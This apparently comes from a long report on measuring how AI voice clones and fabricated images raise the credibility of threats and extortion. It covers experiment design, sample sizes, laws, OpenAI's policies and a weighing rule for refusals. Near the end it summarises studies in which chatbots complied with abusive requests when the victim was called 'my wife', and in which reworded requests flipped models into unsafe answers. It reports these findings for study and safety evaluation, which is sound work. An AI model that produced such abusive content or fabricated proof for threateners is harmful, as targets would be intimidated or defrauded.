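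The experts found the fakes as convincing as the originals, accepting 87% of the fakes and, in an earlier task, 86% of the genuine paragraphs. In that earlier task they were sorting the genuine paragraphs from texts that had nothing to do with ISIS. Without this comparison, the 87% might mean only that they were careless and accepted almost everything. In another task, the researchers warned the experts about AI, and they did only slightly better than guessing. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model dates from about 2022 and wrote a lot of obvious junk, and most of the usable text needed small corrections from someone who knew the group's language. Current models would presumably need less help.

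Bhatti and colleagues' study of voices also shows why a test needs human examples for comparison. Their 22 participants heard the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by synthetic voices, and judged which were which. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human. If the researchers had played only the AI clips, they might have concluded that AI voices sound human. But most listeners also mistook five of the eight human clips for AI. Average accuracy was 37.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners may have heard a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, but with so few participants and only four voices, the result may also be due to chance.

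Signal detection theory offers a standard way to combine the two kinds of answer. It separates how well people distinguish true from false from how ready they are to say "true" at all. The measure of the first is

*d′* = *z*(share of true items accepted) − *z*(share of false items accepted)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that people can't tell the difference. The ISIS figures give a *d′* very close to 0. The averages that Barrington and colleagues report for real and cloned voices work out at about 0.7, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), an overview of voice evidence, reaches the same verdict: listeners keep some sensitivity to synthetic speech, but are too inconsistent for anyone to rely on their judgement.

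Suppose the notice about voice cloning reduces belief in cloned bluffs from 20% to 12%, but also reduces belief in real kidnappings from 60% to 47%. *d′* stays at about 1.1. People have become more sceptical without getting better at telling the two apart, and more of them would ignore a genuine threat.

Outside the laboratory, nobody may ever learn whether someone who made a threat would have carried it out. *Interviewing to assess and manage threats of violence*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, describes a way around this problem. In three experiments with 157, 179 and 120 participants, people played someone making a threat in a fictional dispute. In the first two, the researchers varied whether participants were bluffing, so they knew which threats were real. The results were the opposite of what they had predicted about how a person's intentions would show in what they said. An evaluator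 should therefore build true and false threats into the design instead of relying on experts to tell them apart.

### How many people the study needs

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator has to decide how large an effect the study should be able to detect. Suppose that 10% of people believe the bluff without AI and 20% believe it with a clone, where "believe" means that they put the chance of harm above 50%. The number needed in each group is approximately

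*n* = (1.96 + *k*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.1 and 0.2. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which carries a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. *k* depends on the *power*, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For 80% power *k* is 0.84, and for 95% it is 1.645.

The expression in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.25. Dividing it by 0.1², or 0.01, gives 25. For 80% power, (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, so each group needs 7.84 × 25 = 196 people, or about 200. For 95% power, each group needs about 325. Most social scientists accept 80%, but Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% in uplift studies.

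| Believe without AI | Believe with AI | Difference | Ratio | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 680 | 1,130 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 200 | 325 |
| 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.2 | 350 | 585 |

The full design has three calls, each with and without the notice, so six groups of 325 people make 1,950. That is feasible for an online study, since Schwartz and Horowitz recruited almost as many members of the public across their two surveys. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the group size to about 335 for 80% power and 495 for 95%.

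Some questions, such as whether the notice halves the uplift, require far more people to answer. Suppose a clone raises belief from 10% to 20% among people who haven't read the notice, but only from 10% to 15% among people who have. Detecting that difference in uplift with 95% power would take about 2,430 people in each of the four groups.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent, which they won't be if hundreds of people hear the same recording. One unusually good clone could then produce the whole effect. The solution is to use many recordings. Suppose 16 people hear each one, and answers to the same recording have a correlation of 0.05. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 15 × 0.05, or 1.75, so 325 people per group become about 570, spread over 36 recordings. Playing the same few recordings to more people would help much less.

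The study would need fewer participants if each one judged several calls. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which such designs had standard errors 20% to 58% smaller, and they used one for the MPs, who are hard to recruit. With a fake kidnapping, though, participants who heard the clone straight after the substitute would realise what the study was testing, so the main comparison should use separate groups.

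### Reporting the result

Suppose the evaluator recruits 200 people for each kind of bluff, and 20 believe the ordinary one while 40 believe the clone. The effect can be reported as a difference of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 17) or as an uplift ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.3). Both are correct, but they can give very different impressions.

The ratio can make a small effect sound large. A tool that raises belief from 1% to 2% has the same ratio as one that raises it from 10% to 20%, but out of 10,000 targets the first convinces 100 more people and the second 1,000 more. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts people who believe the threat or people who doubt it. If belief rises from 90% to 98%, the ratio for believers is only 1.09, but the share of doubters, who may be the only people who would have hung up, falls to one fifth, from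 10% to 2%.

The percentage-point difference can make a serious effect sound trivial. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is just 0.2 points, but for a criminal operation that makes 200,000 calls, it means 600 people believe the threat instead of 200. The evaluator should always publish the two original percentages as well, so that readers can work this out. The evaluator should also publish the average stated chance that the threat is real, because a 50% cut-off leaves out people who think a threat is probably a bluff but would still pay.

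A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself show that AI adds nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, in which the evaluator decides in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If each group had 200 people and 10% of each believed the threat, the observed difference would be zero, but the 95% interval would still run from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so the evaluator could not rule out a five-point rise.

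### Participants who know they are safe

The most serious objection to the study is that nobody in it will be afraid for a relative. Calm participants may check details that a terrified parent would miss, or may promise to pay because no real money is at stake. The percentages for each group will therefore be unreliable. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy, since everyone who hears a bluff knows equally well that it is a simulation. But if participants are so sceptical that hardly anyone believes either bluff, the difference will disappear even if clones work well on real families.

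Researchers who study lying face a similar problem, because the lies in their experiments are usually role play. *Detecting Lies via a Theme-Selection Strategy* cites a meta-analysis in which people's ability to detect deception was stable across many different situations, which suggests that such findings are not just products of the laboratory. This is only partly reassuring for research on threats, which needs to measure how fear changes the listener's judgement and can't do so if the listener feels no fear.

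No ethics committee should allow an evaluator to phone parents and falsely tell them that a stranger has taken their child. Such deception is the obvious way to make people afraid, but it would inflict the harm that the study is about. *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (McCarthy and Elson, 2018) describes how legal, ethical and practical concerns limit what researchers can provoke in a laboratory, and research on threats faces the same limits.

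Several milder methods exist. In *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* (Tompkinson, Mileva and colleagues, 2023), 85 students heard simulated bomb threats and rated them as outsiders, much as a juror would. The researchers chose this role partly to spare participants the burden of imagining themselves in danger. *How to activate threat perceptions in behavior research* (Isler, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple technique for making participants feel threatened by illness or scarcity. An evaluator might test whether this mild worry changes the effect of a clone. If uplift grew with even a little anxiety, the main result would probably be an underestimate.

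Volunteers could also consent in advance to receive one simulated scam call at some point in the next month, which would surprise them without deceiving them about the study. This seems acceptable for a threat to close a bank account, but much less acceptable for a kidnapping, because a parent who heard the voice might forget the agreement and be terrified for a few minutes.

### Children and changing beliefs

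Excluding minors is right, but it removes some of the people most at risk, and adult results may not apply to them. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) reports that participants under 25 were much worse than older people at recognising job scams and less likely to find AI-generated help useful. This finding covers only one kind of scam, which uses a job offer rather than a threat, and it doesn't show how much to adjust adult results for a 14-year-old. Evaluators should state that their estimate applies to adults and look elsewhere for evidence about children.

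Results will also go out of date quickly, because AI systems improve and targets learn about them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to save time by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier human studies. That might work for laboratory skills, but for threats the prediction could fail even with perfect benchmarks, because a model that scores the same as last year's may face a more suspicious public. The evaluator would need to repeat at least the baseline and clone groups regularly, and record the date and exact system version with every result.

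The results from participants who read the notice give only an early indication of what will happen as cloning becomes familiar, because reading a paragraph just before a call differs from having known about cloning for years. Practice may not make people good at spotting fakes. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech but did not improve their ability to identify it. People may learn to verify calls instead, which is another reason to time how long verification takes.

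### Keeping the materials out of use

A study of which fakes convince people could help those who make them. Publishing the recordings is an obvious danger, but publishing a detailed analysis could be worse, because a ranking of the features that made some clips more convincing would serve as instructions for making better fakes. The evaluator should publish the size of the effect, the study design and the questions, but withhold the outline, the recordings and any comparison of individual clips.

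Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when other researchers test them with new data. They also report that in fields where authors must share data and code, about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, which others could find because they had access. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a compromise in which national AI safety institutes store study plans in access-controlled repositories and arrange for independent review before data collection begins. For a study of threats, the institute could also give an outside team access to the recordings and data to repeat the analysis.

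### Safer substitutes

An evaluator who can't justify the experiment, or can't get approval for it, can use three other sources of evidence. None involves playing a threat to members of the public, but each leaves more uncertainty about what AI contributes.

Expert panels are the quickest test. In *Assessing Threats of Violence*, Geurts, Granhag and colleagues gave three fictional cases to 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 students and 45 other adults. Participants rated how much each of 57 pieces of information raised or lowered the risk of violence. The three groups' average ratings were very similar, but the professionals agreed with one another more. Their ratings had a typical spread of 1.1 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.5 for students and 1.8 for the other adults. When participants could ask for more information, the professionals asked for more of the details that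 previous research has linked to violence.

A fictional case has no outcome to check against, so the professionals' agreement doesn't show that they were right. They were also estimating whether a threatener would act, while an evaluator of credibility needs to know whether a target would expect them to. Experts would be more useful reviewing the scenario and deciding what a real target would know than standing in for the target.

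Panels of untrained people need to be large because ratings of the same call can vary widely. In the study by Tompkinson and colleagues, the researchers drew random groups of 12 listeners, the size of an English jury. The gap between the highest and lowest threat rating in a group averaged between 58 and 77 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the recording. An evaluator would therefore learn little from asking a dozen colleagues how believable a threat seemed.

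Past cases involve real fear, which experiments lack. In *Assessment procedures in anonymously written threats of harm*, researchers interviewed professional threat assessors about their methods and about a real case in which they had little evidence besides the messages. An evaluator could similarly collect closed police cases and ask assessors what the target had seen, what the target believed and whether AI supplied any of it. As in the sextortion surveys, though, the threateners chose their own methods, so the cases can't isolate AI's effect. Closed cases are also old by definition, and victims may not want strangers to study their cases.

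Helpline records would be the best source on children. A counsellor talks to the target within hours or days, often while the threat still stands, and may hear from young people who would never go to the police. With a caller's permission, a helpline could record the answers to two short questions: how likely did the caller think the person making the threat was to carry it out, and what had that person shown them? The first question would fill a gap in Thorn's survey.

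The records cover only people who were worried enough to seek help. People who laughed at a threat don't call, and neither do some of those who were most ashamed, so an evaluator can't use the records to estimate what share of targets believed the threat. Callers may also not realize that AI was used. Because the counsellor's first duty is to the caller, the questions would have to wait until the child was safe, and some would go unanswered. The records could still help correct an experiment's results. If adults in the study found clones only slightly more convincing, but young callers repeatedly said they gave in when they received a fabricated recording or image, the evaluator would have good reason to think the experiment had underestimated the uplift for children.

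## Comparing laws and developer rules on threats

Legislators have already had to decide whether a threat is itself a harm or only a step towards the harm threatened. Their choices are useful to evaluators because a criminal law has to specify what makes a threat punishable, such as the threatener's purpose, a demand, the target's fear or a lie. Some newer rules do not address threats and instead ban AI tools for what they can produce. AI developers' policies can combine the two approaches.

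### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images of a person online, whether real or fake. A separate paragraph covers anyone who intentionally threatens to publish such an image "for the purpose of intimidation, coercion, extortion, or to create mental distress".

The threatener doesn't have to demand anything, because intending to cause distress is enough. A man who tells his former wife that he will post her pictures can be guilty even if he wants nothing in return. Prosecutors don't have to show that she believed him or was afraid, because the crime depends on what he was trying to do.

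Publishing a real image, or threatening to, carries a maximum sentence of two years if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a minor. The maximums are the same for publishing a fake, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", but only 18 and 30 months for threatening to publish one. Congress gave no reason for this difference in the text. It may have considered fakes less damaging because the person shown can deny that the image is real. Viewers couldn't check that denial from the image alone, because an image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from an authentic one.

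That definition depends on whether a viewer would believe the picture is real, but the woman who receives the threat usually knows it is fake. The definition also excludes crude fakes, although a crude fake nude shared around a school could still humiliate the pupil in it.

It is less clear whether a threatener who has no image is guilty, because the Act doesn't settle whether the image has to exist. A bluffer may well be guilty, since people can threaten things they are unable to do. But a court would also have to decide which maximum sentence applied to an image that was neither real nor forged. It is also unclear whether the Act covers someone who passes off another person's photo as the target's, because it protects people who appear in an image, and this target doesn't.

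The threat paragraph covers only threats to commit the publication offence, so the limits of that offence apply to threats too. The publication offence covers only publication through online services, which leaves out a threat to pin a print to an office noticeboard. It also excludes images that count as child pornography under other federal law. On the Act's wording, a threat to publish such an image of a 14-year-old is therefore not an offence under the threat paragraph. The Act preserves the other federal laws on such images, but a count of convictions under this paragraph would probably leave out much of the sextortion of children.

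A threat that works only because the target believes it is a crime under the Act, but most of the Act's remedies are for victims of publication. When a court convicts someone of publishing an image, it must order restitution and confiscate the proceeds, but these provisions don't mention convictions for threats alone. A target who paid $500 to a blackmailer who never posted anything would have to rely on other laws to get the money back. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, but only after someone has published it.

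### Threats to share an image in England and Wales

Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to threaten to share an image that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state. The threatener must either intend that person, or someone who knows them, to fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about causing that fear. Recklessness here roughly means knowing of the risk and taking it without good reason. As the section stood in February 2026, the threatener did not have to demand anything, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone was afraid.

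This offence relates more closely to threat credibility than the American one, because the fear it concerns is that the threat will be carried out. The frightened person doesn't have to be the one pictured. A man who tells a mother that he will post pictures of her daughter can commit the offence even if the daughter never hears about it.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists or, if it does, that it shows anyone in an intimate state. The offence therefore covers a complete bluff, and it appears to cover a borrowed photo.

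The maximum sentence for threatening to share an image is two years. Sharing one without consent carries the same maximum if the offender meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or did it for sexual gratification. Without either motive, the maximum for sharing is six months, or 51 weeks once another provision comes into force. Someone who threatens to share a picture that never existed can therefore face a longer sentence than someone who thoughtlessly shares a real one. The law ranks these two offenders by intention, and an evaluator who ranked them by the damage done might reverse the order.

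The rule that prosecutors need not prove the image exists predates the present offence. It already applied under a 2021 amendment, in *Offences involving abusive or violent behaviour*, which made it a crime to threaten to disclose a private sexual image with intent to cause distress. The barristers' chambers 5KBW explains that the Online Safety Act 2023 repealed that offence and created the section 66B offences. The need to prove intent to cause distress was widely thought to have kept prosecutions for sharing images low.

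The change of wording matters for threats made for money. Under the old wording, a blackmailer could say he wanted payment and didn't care whether his target was distressed. He can hardly say now that he didn't want her to fear he would post the picture, because that fear was her reason to pay.

### Blackmail, hoaxes and false messages

Neither of these offences requires a demand, whereas blackmail, as people ordinarily understand it, does. A blackmailer may be entirely truthful about what he holds and what he will do with it, while a bomb hoaxer has to be lying about the bomb but may not want anything from anyone. The Martinez call included both a demand and a lie.

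*Communications Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, shows that Parliament has also treated falsity and threats separately in newer law. The Online Safety Act created one offence of false communications and another of threatening communications. Both came into force on 31 January 2024, along with the section 66B offences.

Including only threats with a demand would leave out the fake picture of a gunman that sent a Louisiana school into lockdown, while including only false claims would leave out sextortionists who have a real image. The simplest solution is to record for each case whether there was a demand and whether the claim was true.

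### The EU ban on tools

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amends the EU's AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions depend on what the system generates, so they apply even if nobody publishes the material, threatens anyone with it or asks for money.

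A company that puts such a system on the market breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate this material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it. Because of the second condition, makers of general image generators can't escape the ban by pointing out that they built the system for something else. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so generating a nude by accident doesn't count.

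The preamble lists safeguards a company might adopt, including refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and detection of abuse. These safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company can therefore use its refusal policy to help show that its product is legal. Companies whose systems are meant to make intimate images need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A tick-box like those on most of the voice cloners Consumer Reports checked would presumably not be enough.

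The ban covers audio only if it is sexual, so a cloned voice of a daughter crying for help falls outside it. It also excludes edits to an existing intimate picture that expose no more of the person, such as changing the background or brightness.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

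A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but evaluators shouldn't assume, when setting a baseline, that these tools are unavailable just because they are illegal.

The table compares the three rules in a case where a man threatens to post an intimate picture of a woman online unless she pays him. Both are adults in a place where the rule in question applies.

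| What he has | US threat offence | Threat offence in England and Wales | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real intimate image of her | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| A convincing AI fake | Applies, with a lower maximum sentence | Applies | Applies to the tool and to making the image, but not to the threat |
| Someone else's photo | Doubtful | Appears to apply | Does not apply |
| No image | Unclear | Applies | Does not apply |

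The EU ban can stop a threat from becoming possible, which neither criminal offence does directly. But it does so in only one of the four situations, and even there the man could use a borrowed photo instead.

### From statutes to AI models

The two threat offences support part of the case for counting threat credibility. Both legislatures made it a crime to threaten to share an intimate image, whether or not the person carries out the threat, and in England and Wales someone who has no such image can still go to prison. It would be odd for an evaluator to treat the same conduct as harmless until someone shares an image.

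The offences don't show how much weight credibility should have. Legislators may punish threats partly to prevent publication, and the existence of a crime is no evidence of how often it happens or how much AI adds to it. Credibility uplift is a matter of degree, but these laws mostly deal with whether someone made a threat and why. Both statutes set the same maximum sentence however convincing the threat is, though a judge can take that into account when choosing a sentence below the maximum.

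Courts also have much more information than a model does. By trial, the judge can read the messages, hear from the target and find out whether the target and the defendant had a history. The defendant's purpose is still hard to establish, but the court has some evidence about it. A model may see only a single request for a recording of a frightened woman, which could be for a radio play or for a call like the one in Martinez. Both statutes depend on a state of mind that the model can't observe and a dishonest user will hide.

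The EU ban avoids much of this problem because a company can identify the prohibited output without knowing why the user wants it. A realistic nude of a real person who hasn't agreed to it is wrong whatever the user plans to do with it. Threats have no equivalent output, since the same sentence can come from an abuser, a novelist or a woman warning a violent man that she will call the police. The nearest equivalent is probably a copy of a real person's voice or face, because a company can also ask whether that person agreed to it.

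### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI has a rule of this kind in its *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, which prohibit using someone's likeness, including their voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule depends on consent and on the likely effect on whoever sees or hears the result. A user who cloned the daughter's voice without her consent to make a clip like the one in Martinez would break this rule even if he never mentioned a kidnapping.

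The policies also name threats directly. The table shows how they deal with the main kinds of conduct discussed so far.

| Conduct | Does OpenAI name it? | What the rule turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and intimidation | Yes | What the user is using the service for |
| Extortion | Only as sextortion of under-18s | The use, and the age of the target |
| Hoaxes | No, but there is a ban on deceit | The use |
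| Impersonation | Yes, and the likeness rule also applies | The use, or consent and likely confusion |
| Fabricated sexual images | Yes, as non-consensual intimate content | The content and consent |

Hoaxes and blackmail of adults aren't named in the rules, but this probably makes little practical difference. Blackmailing an adult is using the service for threats and would also fall under a general ban on illicit activities, and a false bomb warning is a form of deceit. However, an evaluator who wrote test requests for each named item would cover sextortion of children but might leave out hoaxes and blackmail of adults.

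Other rules in the same document cover each of the ways AI can help a threatener, whether or not the threat is carried out. The likeness rule covers fabricated proof. A privacy rule bars people from compiling or profiling someone's private information without authorisation. The bans on scams and impersonation apply to long deceptive conversations, and the ban on spam applies to some kinds of mass messaging.

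OpenAI's policies contain no general exception for fiction, staff training or people who have received a threat. The only rule that mentions role play bans underage sexual or violent role play. The policies may not need a general exception, because the rule on threats prohibits using the service to threaten people. A novelist who writes a ransom call isn't threatening anybody, and neither is a blackmail victim who asks whether the message she received is likely to be a bluff. This approach leaves room for legitimate uses without listing them, but it works only if OpenAI can tell how someone is using the service.

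Researchers may have more difficulty, because OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which could include an outside study of whether its models make threats more convincing. OpenAI permits model evaluation and benchmarking, but the permission appears in a passage about training rival models and may not cover such a study. It can also grant exceptions to approved partners case by case. An evaluator planning to run the fake kidnapping experiment on an OpenAI model would be wise to get written approval first.

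OpenAI's rules on threats don't seem to be recent. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises that month's changes, including clearer protections for children and new approval requirements for companies that resell access to its models, but doesn't mention threats or intimidation.

Some OpenAI products have their own rules. OpenAI's undated page *Using Operator in line with our policies* covers ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for its user. The page prohibits users from impersonating people without consent or a legal right to do so, concealing AI's role in an interaction, and engaging in bullying or harassment. The rule against concealing AI's role would apply to an AI caller that posed as a human kidnapper, even if the voice was not a real person's.

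Enforcement depends partly on what OpenAI notices. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, also undated, says the company takes action when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence, which can include revoking access. The same passage cites the company's rules on threats and intimidation. A bluffer, however, has no attack to plan, so he may not ask the questions about weapons or a victim's movements that would reveal a real one, and systems that look for preparations could miss him.

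These rules belong to one company, and a threatener can use another company's model or run one on his own computer. The rules show that a developer can prohibit help with threats even if no dangerous artifact exists, but not how often its models comply.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Usage policies are rules for people, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 opened with a set of red lines, including that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms", such as acts of violence. An empty threat doesn't easily fit that description, because the violence never happens. But the red lines were only the most serious prohibitions, so this doesn't mean the models were free to help with threats.

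On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published an updated Model Spec, which it had reorganised around five values, including minimising harm, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does.

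A test of foreseeable consequences suits threats better than a list of forbidden outputs. If a model can foresee that a recording will make a parent believe her child is in danger, her fear is a consequence even if there is no kidnapper. But the test works only when the model can foresee the harm. A new subsection on context, also described by Newsroom America, explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people intend. A model that remembers a user's earlier complaints about a former partner has a little of the history that a court would have, but it can lose that history if the user opens a new account.

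Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the updated Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, though he considered the old one solid. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. He was writing about the document in general, but requests involving threats are often difficult. Few people need an example to see that a model shouldn't write a ransom demand for a kidnapper. A more useful example would be a woman who wants help telling her former partner to delete her pictures or she will go to the police, because her message contains a demand and a bad consequence for refusing.

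## Deciding when a model should refuse

A woman who wants her former partner to delete her pictures and a man who wants money from his former partner could send a model very similar requests. A developer has to decide how likely bad intent must be before the model refuses, and how much help honest users should lose as a result. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) described this as the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and called for researchers to quantify it.

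### A weighing rule

The expected harm from answering a request depends on three quantities. Let *m* be the chance that the person making the request means to threaten someone, *u* the rise in the threat's chance of success that is due to the model, and *H* the harm a successful threat does. The expected harm is *m* × *u* × *H*. Let *V* be what an honest user loses if the model refuses. Refusing does more good than harm when

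*m* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *m*) × *V*

This *u* is a difference between two chances, unlike the uplift ratio *U*. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls for evaluators to estimate the same kind of difference for each type of user, from novices to states.

Suppose *H* is $5,000, a little less than the Martinez caller collected, and someone asks for a ransom note for a novel. (All the inputs in these examples are invented.) Nearly everyone who asks for this is a writer, so *m* might be 0.001, and most people can write a ransom note unaided, so *u* might be 0.01. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.01 × $5,000, or five cents. The model should write the note if the help is worth even a dollar to a novelist.

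Someone else uploads a photo of a real, named woman and asks the model to make her look like a captive. There are few honest reasons to want this, so *m* might be 0.3. Many people couldn't fabricate this proof convincingly by hand, so *u* might be 0.2. The expected harm is 0.3 × 0.2 × $5,000, or $300. The model should refuse unless each honest user would lose more than about $430. That is unlikely, because most of them could use a picture of a consenting actor.

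The table changes the inputs, with *V* at $1 for the note and $5 for the photo.

| Request | *m* | *u* | Expected harm of answering | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom note for a novel | 0.001 | 0.01 | $0.05 | $1.00 | Answer |
| The same, with more threateners | 0.01 | 0.01 | $0.50 | $0.99 | Answer |
| The same, with more still | 0.05 | 0.01 | $2.50 | $0.95 | Refuse |
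| Photo of a real person as a captive | 0.3 | 0.2 | $300 | $3.50 | Refuse |
| The same, with fewer threateners | 0.03 | 0.2 | $30 | $4.85 | Refuse |
| The same, and the picture helps less | 0.03 | 0.02 | $3 | $4.85 | Answer |

The decision to refuse the photo stays the same if either *m* or *u* is wrong by a factor of ten, but not if both are. A developer who can only guess at the inputs can still use this kind of check to see whether a plausible error would change the decision.

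An experiment on belief could supply an estimate of *u*, but *m* is harder to estimate because few people announce that they plan to threaten someone. One rough guide comes from a Reddit forum about stalking. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar et al., 2026) extracted 2,797 questions about technology-related abuse from victims' posts and 242 from posts that reflected abusive intent. The latter make up about 8% of the total. The share could be higher in a private chat, where nobody else is reading, and an abuser who posed convincingly as a victim would have been counted as one.

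### What money leaves out

Setting *H* at $5,000 counts only what the target pays, but a target who refuses to pay may still be terrified. Adding a term for distress makes the expected harm *m* × (*u* × *H* + *f* × *F*), where *f* is the rise in the chance of serious distress and *F* is the harm that distress does. If the captive photo makes serious distress 50 percentage points more likely, and that distress is as bad as losing $3,000, the expected harm rises from $300 to $750. For a death threat with no demand, the first term is zero, so all of the expected harm comes from distress.

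Suicide is much harder to include because its probability is small and unknown, while the loss is enormous. If one extra sextortion threat in 10,000 led to a death, and the developer valued a life at $10 million, each extra threat would add $1,000 of expected harm, which equals *u* × *H* for the photo. If the chance were one in 1,000, the added harm would be $10,000, and the rest of the calculation would matter little. The probability can't be derived from the known correlation between sextortion and suicide attempts.

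The rule is only useful for requests that both honest and dishonest people make. Nobody has an honest use for a fabricated sexual image of a real child, so *V* is zero and the model should always refuse.

A total in dollars also gives the same weight to $5,000 lost by a pensioner and $5,000 lost by a large company. Measuring in dollars can understate *V* too. A novelist loses a few minutes to a refusal, but a frightened person asking what to do about a threat may lose the only advice they were willing to seek.

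### Signals of intent

The content of a request can raise or lower *m*. Four features are useful signals, although each appears in some honest requests and is missing from some dangerous ones.

| Signal | Honest request that has it | Dangerous request that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A real, identifiable target | A tenant's letter to a named landlord | A message whose intended recipient the user never mentions |
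| A demand | A reminder about an unpaid invoice | A recording of a woman crying and apologising |
| False evidence of harm | A prop for a film about a kidnapping | A message from someone who holds a real intimate image |
| A request for greater fear | A horror writer's second draft | A vague message that only the target would recognise as a threat |

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should count. Suppose the request for a ransom note includes a real woman's name and street, and threateners include such details 50 times as often as novelists do. The odds that the user is a threatener rise from 1:999 to 50:999, so *m* rises to about 4.8%. The expected harm is now $2.38, which exceeds the $1 value of the help. The model could still offer to write the note about an invented person, which would serve a novelist almost as well.

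A request for false evidence about a real person is probably the strongest sign of misuse. A film-maker who needs false evidence can use an actor, and a tenant writing a demand letter has to name the landlord but has no reason to fake anything. Other combinations are weaker signs, since many honest letters contain, for example, both a demand and a real name.

Models can also base refusals on the wrong detail, such as the victim's relationship to the user. In December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*) gave six chatbots 1,600 prompts each, asking for short first-person messages justifying digital abuse of a woman, including tracking, harassment and threats. Four chatbots refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97%. The researchers also tested 300 matched pairs of prompts that differed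 only in how they described the woman. When a phrase such as "my wife" replaced one such as "a stranger", ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often.

Lyu and her co-authors chose more of these pairs from scenarios in which models had already complied, so the multiples describe weak spots rather than everyday use. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a partner usually has the shared history and physical access that make a threat credible. The word "wife" is therefore a poor reason for a model to be less cautious. The researchers suggest that the effect may arise because ordinary and abusive messages between couples look alike in the text models learn from.

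### How well models infer intent

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested whether 20 models adjust their help to a user's intent. It used 115 sets of requests, each containing benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, along with rewordings of the ambiguous version. A model's answers to the rewordings were all safe in 53% of cases, all unsafe in 21%, and mixed in the other 25%, although the meaning hadn't changed.

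Threats may be one of the easier areas for deciding when a model should refuse. The models were most consistent on physical harm and on hate and harassment, a category that includes intimidation and coercion. They were least consistent on hazardous substances and on the misuse of private data, and someone making a threat may want private data in order to seem more dangerous. The requests were synthetic and single-turn, and newer models are now available.

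Models sometimes answered unsafely even when they could identify the risk. Uppaal and her co-authors took ambiguous requests that a model had answered unsafely, showed it each request again and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 in particular often chose a limited answer or a refusal. Mai and colleagues saw a similar inconsistency in their fraud tests, where the same model refused a question about gathering intelligence in one run, citing malicious intent, and supplied technical details in another.

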